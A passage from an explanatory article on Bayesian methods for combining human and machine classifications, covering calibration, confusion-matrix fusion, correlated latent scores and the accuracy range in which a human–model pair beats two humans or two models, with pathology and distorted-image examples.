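# Bayesian accounts of human–AI complementarity: when a learning-to-complement system improves on its human counterpart

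## What does it mean for a human–AI team to improve, and compared with whom?

Human–AI complementarity is the idea that a person and a machine-learning model can answer a question better together than either could alone. Much of the research concerns classification, where each case has one right answer from a short list. Examples include identifying the animal in a photograph, detecting a fake hotel review, and diagnosing a disease from a tissue sample. Bayesian accounts treat the person and the model as two imperfect sources of evidence, and use probability theory to work out how much combining them improves the answer.

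Pathology is a typical case, where an expert's label is good evidence of what the tissue is but not conclusive. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard Sample Aware Noise Robust Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, had three pathologists sort small patches of colon slides from Chaoyang Hospital in Beijing into four classes: normal tissue, serrated (saw-toothed) growths, adenomas (benign, but able to turn cancerous) and adenocarcinomas (cancer). The three disagreed on about 40% of the training patches, or roughly a quarter of all patches, since the test set held only those on which they were unanimous. In *Learn like a Pathologist* (2020), seven gastrointestinal pathologists sorted 3,152 images of colon polyps into just two types, and any two of them agreed on average 72.9% of the time.

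Suppose a pathologist labels a patch "adenoma". A model trained on thousands of such patches gives a 60% probability of a serrated growth and a 40% probability of an adenoma. A third component takes her label and the model's probabilities and outputs a joint label, and she has no control over how it uses hers. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) calls this component a consolidator.

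### Who gives the final answer

The consolidator is an example of a computed combination, and training a system to produce one is called learning to complement (L2C). In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) mention a case from astronomy, in which researchers found supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. In an early case from pathology, Wang and colleagues combined AI and human diagnoses of breast cancer metastases and cut the human error rate by about 85%, according to *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020).

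Learning to defer (L2D) trains a system to decide, for each case, whether the model or the person answers, instead of combining their predictions. In online content moderation, for example, a model often removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a human moderator. As Nalisnick and colleagues set it out, if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer exactly when the person's chance of being right on that case exceeds the probability of the model's top label. Because deferring always returns one partner's answer, it can never be right when both are wrong, whereas a computed combination can be, since it may produce a label that neither partner ranked first.

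Researchers have not always followed this division when naming their methods. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) introduced the phrase "learning to complement", but its system looks for cases that are hard for the machine and asks a person about them, which is closer to a hand-over. Zhang and colleagues use "learning to complement" (L2C) for joint predictions.

Another arrangement is advice, in which the person sees the model's output, thinks about it, and decides. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, stress that the final answer comes from a cognitive process rather than a statistical one, since the person has to judge when the model is worth following and may judge badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, and the person made the final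 decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems. Most of the evidence on human–AI teams is therefore about advice, which a theory of computed combination does not directly describe.

### Better than whom

The most lenient standard is gain over the human, which means that the team is more accurate than the same person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this human augmentation. Steyvers and Kumar regard it as a bare minimum, because a person who is less accurate than the model can meet it by copying every answer, and it is then unclear why the person is involved. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, however, the model cannot be used alone, so the useful comparison is with the person working unaided.

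Gain over the better member is a stricter standard, requiring the team to be more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) write the condition as L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is the error over a set of cases. Other authors call this synergy, complementary team performance, or complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends it as the measure to engineer for.

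An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, shows how much these two standards can differ. The experiment used two tasks with the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy, and in both tasks the person saw the model's prediction before answering.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Team | Gain over the human | Gain over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
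| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The hotel-review team did better than people alone, so the model helped them, but the team was a failure if the model could have been used by itself, because the model alone did better still. The bird team did better than either people or the model alone, even though the model was the weaker of the two.

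A stricter comparison comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, the paper at the centre of the dispute described below. They compare pairs with pairs. A human–machine pair shows complementarity only if it is more accurate than a pair of humans and also more accurate than a pair of machines:

A(human, machine) > max{A(human, human), A(machine, machine)}

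This gain over same-kind pairs matters to someone who can get two opinions and is deciding where to get the second. Take a pathologist who is right 80% of the time. If adding a model brings the joint label to 84% and adding a colleague brings it to 86%, the hybrid pair is more accurate than the pathologist alone but less accurate than two pathologists. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, made this kind of comparison on 2,133 written medical cases and found that adding one of the two best language models to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician.

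If the combination makes ideal use of the opinions it receives, a pair that passes the strictest test also passes the more lenient ones. An ideal rule could always ignore a second opinion, so adding one cannot lower its accuracy on average. Two humans or two machines are therefore at least as accurate as one. A hybrid pair that beats both same-kind pairs must then also beat each of its own members, including the human. The reverse does not hold, as the pathologist with the 86% colleague shows.

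Authors use different tests for "complementarity". Steyvers and Kumar define it as beating the human or the AI in isolation and cite the 2022 paper for this, although that paper's formal definition compares pairs. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, write of teams that outperform "either humans alone or AI systems alone", which leaves some doubt about whether a team must beat both.

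All of these measures are also relative. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and a poor model can count as complementary merely by doing less badly together than either does alone. The human baseline can change, too. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between two waves of the study, and the type of AI assistance that had worked best before no longer gave a significant improvement.

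### From two answers to one probability

A few concepts from probability carry the rest of the argument, and the colon patch can illustrate most of them.

Confidence is the probability or rating that a partner attaches to an answer, such as the model's 60% for "serrated" or a pathologist's tick beside "medium". Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right: of all the patches to which a calibrated model gives 60% for "serrated", 60 in 100 are serrated. The general definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use starts by sorting cases into groups. A model is calibrated for that grouping if the probability it gives a label equals the label's average probability within the group:

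f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x))

Here x is the case, y the label, f_y(x) the model's probability for that label, and Φ(x) the group to which the case belongs. The usefulness of calibration depends on how fine the groups are. If all patches were in a single group, a model that always returned the overall share of each class would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one patch from another. Confidence helps a team when it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence did this, and found that better separation gave teams larger gains over their better member.

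Bayes' rule combines the pathologist's answer, "adenoma", with the model's 40% probability for that class. The probability before her answer is known is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The rule multiplies the prior of each class by the probability that she would give this answer if that class were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities of her answers come from her confusion matrix, a table of how often a labeller gives each answer for each true class. If she writes "adenoma" for 80% of true adenomas and 10% of serrated growths, adenoma scores 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 and serrated scores 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The posterior for adenoma is then 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%, so the joint label is "adenoma", although the model's own first choice was serrated.

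Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, built their method on this calculation. In symbols, with h for the person's answer and c(y, h) for the confusion-matrix entry:

P(y | h, f) = c(y, h) · f_y / Σ c(y′, h) · f_y′

where the sum runs over all the classes y′.

The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true class is known, one partner's output gives no further information about the other's. A badly stained patch can violate this assumption by misleading both partners in the same way. Suppose that on patches where the model's probabilities are split 60 to 40, the pathologist mistakes serrated growths for adenomas 30% of the time instead of her usual 10%. The score for serrated is then 0.18, and the posterior for adenoma falls from 84% to 64%. A system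 that relied on her overall confusion matrix would still give 84%, which is far too high.

Error correlation describes how much two partners tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong on 20 of 100 patches. If they are wrong on the same 20, choosing between their answers gains nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only about 4, and at least one has the right label on the other 96. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, identify this correlation as a key factor in what a decision-maker can gain from an AI's predictions.

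Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why a person and a model might err on different cases. The two may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the model has only the scan. They may also process the same information differently.

### The disputed condition

*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, January 2026) presents a learning-to-complement (L2C) system designed to work with people whose labels were not used in its training. The accuracy of one expert in the Chaoyang data fell slightly, from 99.6% alone to 99.3% after the system revised the labels. The paper attributes this drop to a general law. It states that theory shows an L2C system's improvement is "contingent upon the model outperforming its human counterpart", and cites Steyvers and colleagues for that theory.

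Pitawela and colleagues measure gain over the human by comparing the accuracy of a person's labels before and after revision, but the formal result they cite concerns gain over same-kind pairs. Whether a condition for one kind of gain also holds for the other is a mathematical question. It matters in practice because L2CU applies the condition as a rule. Before pairing anyone with the system, it compares that person's accuracy with the model's on a small validation set and excludes anyone who is at least as accurate as the model. If the condition is sound, the rule protects experts from a system that would only make their labels worse; otherwise, it excludes some people who would have improved.

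## How does a Bayesian model combine a person's answer with a model's?

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, built two Bayesian models that combine a person's answer with a model's. The confusion-matrix method, from *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, takes only a label from the person and assumes that the person's and the model's outputs are independent once the true class is known. The correlated-score model, which Steyvers and colleagues published a few months later, also takes the person's confidence and estimates how strongly those outputs depend on each other.

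### Multiplying a confusion matrix by the model's probabilities

The formula given earlier for the confusion-matrix method is a simplified form of Bayes' rule. With h again for the person's answer and f for the model's output, the full rule is:

P(y | h, f) = P(h | y, f) · P(y | f) / P(h | f)

For a calibrated model, P(y | f) is f_y, and the denominator only rescales the results. The difficult term is P(h | y, f), the chance that the person gives answer h when the true class is y and the model's output is f. A neural network outputs a list of decimals that almost never recurs exactly, so nobody could collect enough of a pathologist's labels to estimate that chance for every possible output.

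Conditional independence removes the difficulty because P(h | y, f) then equals P(h | y), the entry c(y, h) in her confusion matrix. The posterior for each class y is therefore proportional to c(y, h) · f_y.

Take a colon patch that could be a serrated growth, an adenoma or an adenocarcinoma, and a pathologist with this invented confusion matrix:

| True class | Writes "serrated" | Writes "adenoma" | Writes "adenocarcinoma" |
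|---|---|---|---|
| Serrated | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Adenoma | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 5% | 30% | 65% |

Each row adds up to 100%, because it covers all the answers she could give for one true class. The columns need not. Suppose she writes "adenoma", while the model gives 50% to serrated, 10% to adenoma and 40% to adenocarcinoma. Only the "adenoma" column now matters:

| Class | Model's probability | Chance that she writes "adenoma" | Product | Posterior |
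|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrated | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Adenoma | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 32% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 48% |

The joint label is adenocarcinoma, which neither partner ranked first. The model gives an adenoma a low probability, and the pathologist mislabels cancers as adenomas much more often than she does serrated growths, so cancer best explains the two outputs together. The joint label can also match one partner's first choice. In a real example from Kerrigan and colleagues, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear "dog", the network gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%, and the combination was "bear" at 74%.

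The model's probabilities matter because they change from case to case. If both partners supplied only labels, a weighted vote could never be more accurate than the better partner, because it would always follow the one with the larger weight. With probabilities, the joint label can follow either partner, depending on the model's confidence. Suppose there are two classes and a person is right 80% of the time on each. Her answer gives odds of 4 to 1 for the class she chose, so the joint label follows her unless the model gives more than 80% to the other class.

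### Correcting an overconfident network

The derivation replaced P(y | f) with f_y, which is valid only if the model is calibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model alone makes the same predictions as before.

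However, correcting the network's probabilities with a temperature can change the combined result a great deal. Suppose the network's raw probabilities for the colon patch were 59.5% serrated, 2.4% adenoma and 38.1% adenocarcinoma. Applying a temperature of 2 means taking their square roots and rescaling, which gives the 50%, 10% and 40% used above. Without that correction, the posterior for adenoma would have been 10% instead of 32%, and the pathologist's answer would have counted for much less than it should.

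Kerrigan and colleagues tested the effect of calibration by changing only a network's temperature, which left its accuracy unchanged. At very low temperatures, the joint error rate approached the network's own because the combined answer was almost always the network's. At very high temperatures, it approached the person's error rate. The calibrated version produced fewer joint errors than the over- and underconfident versions tested. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much they help the same person.

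### Learning from ten labelled cases, or from none

The method has to learn one temperature and one confusion matrix. The matrix is harder to learn because with 16 classes it has 256 entries, and ten labelled cases would leave nearly all of them empty. Empty entries are dangerous because an estimated probability of zero rules out a class, however high a probability the model assigns it.

Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a prior guess at the matrix, in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions. The prior works like a set of imaginary cases, as if the pathologist had already labelled, say, ten patches from each true class, eight correctly and one with each of the two wrong labels. If she then labels two real adenomas correctly, the most probable value for her accuracy on adenomas rises from 8/10 to 10/12, or 83%, and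 the value for each kind of mistake on them falls to 1/12 rather than to zero.

The researchers use the network's accuracy on its own training data to set the diagonal of this prior. Before seeing any of the person's labels, they guess that she is about as accurate as the network, and equally accurate on every class. They also place a normal prior on the logarithm of the temperature. It is centred on 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.6, because they expect the network to be overconfident.

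Ten labelled cases, each with the person's label, the model's output and the true class, can be enough because they only have to adjust a reasonable starting guess. Training the network itself took far more. In the experiments, a handful of cases was enough to make the joint label more accurate than either partner's. Calibration improved just as quickly. For one network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 5.2 percentage points to 3.0 with ten cases, and it was still 3.0 with 5,000.

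Ten cases are too few to reveal an unusual pattern of mistakes, though. The pathologist above calls 30% of cancers adenomas, but a prior that treats all classes alike would start that entry in the confusion matrix at 10%. If the entry were 10%, the combination would label the same patch an adenoma, with 47% probability, and miss the probable cancer. In these experiments, the confusion matrix usually described a mix of participants. Each had labelled only a small share of the images, so the researchers picked one participant's label at random for each image. The combinations performed about as well when the researchers fitted a separate matrix for each participant.

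A variant uses expectation–maximisation to estimate the model's parameters without true labels. It starts with a provisional confusion matrix and temperature, and applies Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each possible true class in every case. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the parameters, counting each case fractionally in the matrix. The colon patch above would count as 0.48 of a cancer that the pathologist called an adenoma, 0.32 of an adenoma that she got right, and 0.20 of a serrated growth that she called an adenoma. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. The approach builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the right answers.

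This variant needed more human labels than the version with true labels, but it too learned combinations that beat both partners. It is more vulnerable when the partners' errors are not independent. It relies mainly on agreement between the partners as evidence that either is right, so a mistake they both make looks like a correct answer.

### When the same evidence counts twice

Kerrigan and colleagues assumed independence because fully describing how the partners' outputs vary together would need further assumptions and more parameters, though they did not expect it to hold exactly. They also point to earlier work showing that a rule built on independence can still pick the best label when the assumption is false. For example, a posterior of 95% that should be 70% leads to the same label. In their two image collections, the dependence seemed fairly weak, although it was stronger for heavily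 distorted pictures, which were hard for both partners.

The assumption remains common. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for several people, devised earlier by Singh and colleagues, which multiplies the model's probability by one confusion-matrix entry per person. With several people the assumption is more demanding, because the people must also be independent of one another. *PLACO* also uses the confusion matrices to decide whom to ask. In the colon example, the three products add up to 0.25, which is the chance that this pathologist would write "adenoma", judging from the model's output alone. The system can repeat this sum for each possible answer to predict what each person is most likely to say, and so choose a cheap and useful group before paying for any labels.

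*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that independence is most plausible on easy cases, where people make few mistakes and those mistakes look random. It is least plausible on hard cases where the person and the model both fail systematically, such as a particular group of patients or images with a visual artefact. A second opinion would be most valuable on these hard cases.

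Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule gives wrong probabilities even with an ideal model. Suppose the network has extracted everything the image reveals about the class, and the pathologist sees only the same image. The network's 50%, 10% and 40% are exactly right and remain so whatever she writes, because her answer contains no new evidence. But the rule still multiplies, so if she writes "serrated", the products are 0.425, 0.01 and 0.02, and the posterior for serrated rises from 50% to 93%. This happens because the rule counts the evidence in the image twice, once through the network and once through her.

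They tested the consequences on photographs of skin lesions, using classifiers as stand-ins for people. One simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, while the model had only the image. Their joint predictions were best when the model was best calibrated. Another simulated person was the same network as the model, given the same image, and joint accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated version of the model. With real human labels for distorted photographs, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. This need not contradict the earlier finding that calibration beats marked over- or underconfidence, since the best temperature may be close to the calibrated one but not equal to it. However, calibrating the model better can make the joint predictions worse when the person and the model share evidence.

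A confusion matrix also loses information about the person because it averages over easy and hard patches. Her "adenoma" counts the same whether the patch was obvious or she was close to guessing. A confidence rating can restore some of that information.

### Giving the partners correlated scores

Steyvers and colleagues use such ratings and drop the independence assumption. They use a generative model, which describes how a true label could have produced everything they observe, and infer the label from those observations.

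Suppose the patch is in fact an adenocarcinoma. For each possible label, the model draws a pair of hidden scores, one for the person (H) and one for the machine (M), from a two-dimensional normal distribution:

(λ_H, λ_M) ~ Normal(means (a_H, a_M), standard deviations σ_H and σ_M, correlation ρ) for the true label

(λ_H, λ_M) ~ Normal(means (b_H, b_M), standard deviations σ_H and σ_M, correlation ρ) for every other label

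The means a and b are a partner's average scores for right and wrong labels, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. Accuracy depends on the signal strength, (a − b)/σ, which is the gap between the means relative to the scatter. With a = 1, b = −1 and σ = 1, the true label's score is on average two standard deviations above the others. The latent correlation ρ measures how strongly the two partners' scores vary together once the true label is fixed. If ρ is positive, a smear that raises the person's score for "adenoma" tends to raise the machine's as well, whether or not the patch is an adenoma. If ρ is zero, the scores are independent given the true label, as in the confusion-matrix method.

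The model then turns the scores into probabilities by computing e^λ / (1 + e^λ) for each label and rescaling the results to add up to one. Machine scores of 1 for serrated, −1 for adenoma and 0 for adenocarcinoma become 49%, 18% and 33%. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from a network's output, but the pathologist's remain hidden because asking a person to rate every label on every image is impractical.

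Suppose her hidden probabilities are 18% serrated, 49% adenoma and 33% adenocarcinoma. She does not always choose the most probable label, and the parameter τ sets how noisy her choice is. The chance that she writes a given label is proportional to e^(γ/τ), where γ is her hidden probability for it. At τ = 0.1 she writes "adenoma" 79% of the time, "adenocarcinoma" 17% and "serrated" 4%. At τ = 1 these become 39%, 33% and 28%, so her choice is close to random. Although τ and T are both called "temperature", τ describes human inconsistency and plays no part in calibrating the machine.

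Her confidence rating depends on the hidden probability of the label she chose. The parameters c are the cut-points that divide this probability into bands. With cut-points at 40% and 70%, for example, a hidden probability of 49% falls in the band for "medium". The last parameter, δ, controls how strictly the rating follows the bands. Depending on its value, she may almost always tick "medium" at 49%, or quite often tick "low" or "high" instead. This is called an ordered probit model.

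In this basic form the model treats all wrong labels alike, so it cannot represent a pathologist who confuses cancers with adenomas more often than with serrated growths. Steyvers and colleagues therefore tested adding a component that corrects for errors on particular classes. On the most distorted images in their experiment, the full combination was 74.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the human ratings, to 72.2% without the class-specific correction, and to 70.1% when the machine supplied only labels.

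### Working backwards to the true label

Steyvers and colleagues estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, because too many quantities are unknown for a simple formula: the true labels of new cases, the person's scores, and all the parameters. The method starts with a guess at every unknown quantity and repeatedly changes the guesses, so that it visits each combination of values roughly in proportion to its probability given the data. If the label of a new patch is "adenocarcinoma" in 5,300 of 10,000 visits, its posterior probability is 53%. The same run also estimates ρ and the uncertainty in that estimate.

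A simplified case shows what ρ does to the answer. Take two equally likely labels and two partners with the same signal strength, and suppose that both partners' scores are visible. The logarithm of the joint odds is then the sum of the partners' separate log odds, divided by 1 + ρ. If each partner alone would give 80% to the same label, each contributes odds of 4 to 1:

| Latent correlation ρ | Joint odds | Joint probability |
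|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The two middle values are close to those Steyvers and colleagues estimated in their image experiment, about 0.4 for a person and a network and about 0.7 for two people. A rule that assumes independence would give 94% in every row.

Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, reach the same general conclusion with a different distribution, in which the partners' probabilities themselves correlate. The stronger the correlation, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty, and at a correlation of 1 uncertainty should not fall at all. They also note that Winkler, Lindley and French had described experts' opinions with correlated normal distributions before anyone applied such methods to machine classifiers. The distinctive step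 in the correlated-score model is to use the same sort of hidden score for two different kinds of output: a full list of probabilities from a machine, and one label with a rough rating from a person.

### What each model needs, and how it can fail

| | Confusion-matrix method | Correlated-score model |
|---|---|---|
| From the person | A label | A label and a confidence rating |
| From the machine | Probabilities, after calibration | Probabilities; fitting a, b and σ allows for overconfidence |
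| Relation between partners | Independent given the true class | Correlation estimated from the data |
| Human mistakes | A separate rate for each pair of classes | All wrong labels alike, unless a class-specific correction is added |
| Human parameters | For one person or for a group | One set for everybody |
| True labels | About ten cases, or none in the variant | A set of training cases |
| Calculation | One multiplication per class | Many rounds of simulation |

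Estimating the dependence does not fully prevent double-counting, because the correlated-score model uses a single ρ for all images. If the partners err together on badly stained patches and independently on clean ones, an average correlation will be too low for the bad patches and too high for the clean ones. The model will then still double-count some evidence on the bad patches, where this does the most harm. The estimate is also less certain for pairs that include a person, because one rating per image gives much less information about the hidden scores than a machine's full list of probabilities.

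The shared human parameters matter more for the dispute over L2CU. Steyvers and colleagues gave all participants the same a, b, σ, τ, c and δ because they had few observations of each person, though they note that the model could allow for individual differences. As it stands, a label from an expert who is right 99.6% of the time would count no more than an average colleague's label with the same rating. The combined answers could easily be less accurate than an outstanding expert alone, even when a combination fitted to that expert would not be. The confusion-matrix method can avoid this problem, given enough of the expert's own labels.

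Logistic regression is simpler than the Bayesian correlated-score model and may also predict better. It adds up weighted pieces of evidence and converts the total into a probability. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the correlated-score model and compared the two methods in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. In their regression, each partner contributes one number, whose sign shows which answer that partner chose and whose size shows how confident the partner was. The regression was more accurate both on lightly distorted photographs and on a task in which people and language models had to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from an altered one. It ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model was orders of magnitude slower. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian model lost information by converting continuous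 confidence into a few ratings.

Regression can also reduce double-counting without a model of hidden scores. It fits the partners' weights together, so partners who tend to repeat each other's evidence receive smaller weights than they would if fitted separately. The confusion-matrix rule is a special case of logistic regression that takes the person's weights from the confusion matrix and the machine's from calibration, with no adjustment for overlap. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried the unrestricted regression, which made slightly fewer errors in some cases but needed far more labelled data.

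## How close in accuracy must the partners be to beat two humans or two models?

Steyvers and colleagues also used the correlated-score model to work out when a human–model pair is more accurate than both a pair of humans and a pair of models. In general, the human and the model must be fairly close in accuracy, and how large the gap can be depends on how strongly the partners' scores correlate.

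### One number for each pair

If both partners' scores are available for every label, the best rule weights each partner's scores, adds them for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. Its accuracy depends on r, the number of standard deviations between the true label's average total and a wrong label's average total. For a single partner, r is the signal strength.

With L possible labels, the pair's accuracy is

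A = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) · φ(x − r) dx

where x runs over all values from minus infinity to infinity. Here φ is the standard normal bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from that curve falls below x. The true label's total is a draw from a bell curve centred on r, while each wrong label's total is a draw from one centred on zero. For any value x of the true label's total, Φ(x)^(L−1) is the chance that all the wrong labels fall below it. The factor φ(x − r) weights that chance by how likely x is.

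With two labels, the integral simplifies to Φ(r/√2), so an r of 1.5 gives 85.6% accuracy. With 16 labels, any of the 15 wrong ones could score highest, so the same r gives only about 42%.

Raising r shifts the true label's curve to the right and leaves the others where they are, so accuracy always rises with r. Two pairs doing the same task have the same L, so the pair with the higher r is more accurate, and comparing them doesn't require solving the integral.

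Write d_H and d_M for the signal strengths of the human and the model. The three formulas are:

Two humans: r_HH = d_H · √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))

Two models: r_MM = d_M · √(2 / (1 + ρ_MM))

Human and model: r_HM = √((d_H² + d_M² − 2·ρ_HM·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

If two humans' scores are uncorrelated, r_HH is √2 times d_H, the signal strength of one human. If the correlation is 1, r_HH equals d_H, and the second human adds nothing. The formula for the mixed pair uses the best weights, which are proportional to d_H − ρ_HM·d_M for the human and d_M − ρ_HM·d_H for the model. A partner gets less weight if its signal is weaker or its scores largely repeat the other's.

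Steyvers and colleagues write a/σ where these formulas have d, and use a single σ for the mixed pair. In effect, they set the average score of wrong labels to zero and put both partners on the same scale. This loses no information because it only shifts and rescales all of a partner's scores together.

The theorem makes other assumptions that matter more. It treats the two humans as exchangeable, so neither is better than the other, and does the same for the two models. The formulas also leave out τ, c and δ, the parameters for a person's inconsistent choices and rough confidence ratings. They therefore describe a combination that uses a person's exact hidden scores, with every signal strength and correlation known in advance. Real pairs should do somewhat worse than the formulas predict. Two humans probably lose more accuracy than a mixed pair, since both humans report their scores imperfectly.

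### A band of permitted accuracies

In this example, a pathologist choosing between two classes has a signal strength of 1.5, so she is right 85.6% of the time. The correlation is 0.4 between a human and a model, and 0.7 between two humans or between two models. These correlations are close to the values estimated in the image experiment.

For two such pathologists, r_HH = 1.5 × √(2/1.7) = 1.627, which corresponds to an accuracy of 87.5%. The second pathologist adds about two percentage points. To beat this pair, the mixed pair needs an r above 1.627. Squaring both sides and putting in the numbers gives:

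(2.25 + d_M² − 1.2·d_M) / 0.84 > 2.647

d_M² − 1.2·d_M + 0.0265 > 0

This holds if d_M is above 1.178, meaning that the model alone is more than 79.7% accurate.

The mixed pair must also beat two models, for which r_MM² = 2·d_M²/1.7 = 1.176·d_M²:

(2.25 + d_M² − 1.2·d_M) / 0.84 > 1.176·d_M²

This holds as long as d_M is below 1.911, or 91.2% accuracy. The mixed pair is therefore the best of the three if the model's own accuracy lies between about 79.7% and 91.2%. Five possible models show how the ranking changes:

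| Model's signal strength | Model alone | Two models | Human and model | Two humans | Most accurate pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 87.5% | Two humans |
| 1.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% | Human and model |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | Human and model |
| 1.8 | 89.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 87.5% | Human and model |
| 2.0 | 92.1% | 93.7% | 93.5% | 87.5% | Two models |

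This result does not require the model to outperform the human. A model almost six points less accurate than the pathologist can still give her a better second opinion than an equally accurate colleague. The 76.0% model is too weak for that, although she is still slightly more accurate with it than alone. The 92.1% model would benefit more from a second model of the same quality than from her, so their pair does not beat two models.

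The upper limit applies only if such a second model exists and makes partly different errors. Running one network twice gives the same answers both times, so ρ_MM would be 1 and the upper limit would disappear.

The first inequality also holds when the model is less than 50.6% accurate, which is barely better than chance. The model's weight in the combination is then negative. Its scores carry almost no information about the true label, but they share some random error with the pathologist's, so subtracting a fraction of them cancels part of her error. For the same reason, a higher mixed correlation does not always reduce the mixed pair's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues show that it does so only if the weaker partner's signal strength, divided by the stronger partner's, is greater than the correlation, which in the example means a d_M above 0.6. A negative weight has little practical importance,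 because cancelling error this way requires the pathologist's exact scores, and a label with a three-step rating is far too coarse.

### Why the band exists and what sets its width

The band in the example exists because the mixed correlation is lower than the same-kind correlations. If all three were 0.4, no mixed pair could beat both same-kind pairs. A model weaker than the pathologist would help her less than a second pathologist would, a stronger model would do better with a second model, and an equally accurate one would only produce a tie. If the mixed correlation fell to zero while the same-kind correlations stayed at 0.7, the band would widen to between 67.2% and 99.4%, so even with fully independent errors, a mixed pair would not always be the best choice.

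The limits depend on the ratio between the two signal strengths. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the model's signal strength must be between 0.79 and 1.27 times the human's, however good the human is. The corresponding range in percentage points can vary widely. For a person who is 99% accurate on two classes, the model must be between 96.6% and 99.8% accurate. With 16 classes, the signal strengths from the example correspond to a human accuracy of about 42% and a range for the model of about 31% to 56%. A rule such as "within five points of the human" would therefore not carry over from one task to another.

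### The test on distorted photographs

Steyvers and colleagues tested the theory on a data set now called ImageNet-16H. They took 1,200 photographs, divided equally among 16 classes such as bear, boat, oven and keyboard, and distorted each one with phase noise at four strengths, which gave 4,800 images. A photograph can be described as a sum of overlapping waves of light and dark. Phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount, which breaks up edges and shapes.

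Each of 145 participants labelled 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. This produced 28,997 labels, with at least six for every image.

The models were five image-recognition networks: AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19. To vary their accuracy, the researchers tested each network after four amounts of tuning on distorted images: none, part of one pass through the training images, one full pass and ten passes. Some of the tuned VGG-19 and DenseNet161 networks were more accurate than people on the most distorted images.

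People and networks often failed on different images. On some pictures of birds, boats, bears and ovens, at most one of six participants was right and all six reported low confidence, while at least four of the five networks were right. On some pictures of cars, cats and bears, all six participants were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. These are extreme cases chosen as illustrations, but the estimated correlations show the same pattern across the whole data set. For lightly distorted images and networks tuned for one pass, the latent correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, about 0.7 for two people, and only 0.4 for a person and a network. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the networks' probabilities to a few confidence levels like those the participants used, so it is not simply a result of people and networks reporting confidence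 in different forms.

To test the band, the researchers compared the accuracy of human–network pairs, pairs of humans, and pairs of different networks. They estimated the Bayesian model's parameters on three quarters of the images, measured accuracy on the rest, and rotated which quarter was held out. Four levels of distortion, four levels of tuning and 20 ways of choosing a network and its alternative partner gave 320 comparisons.

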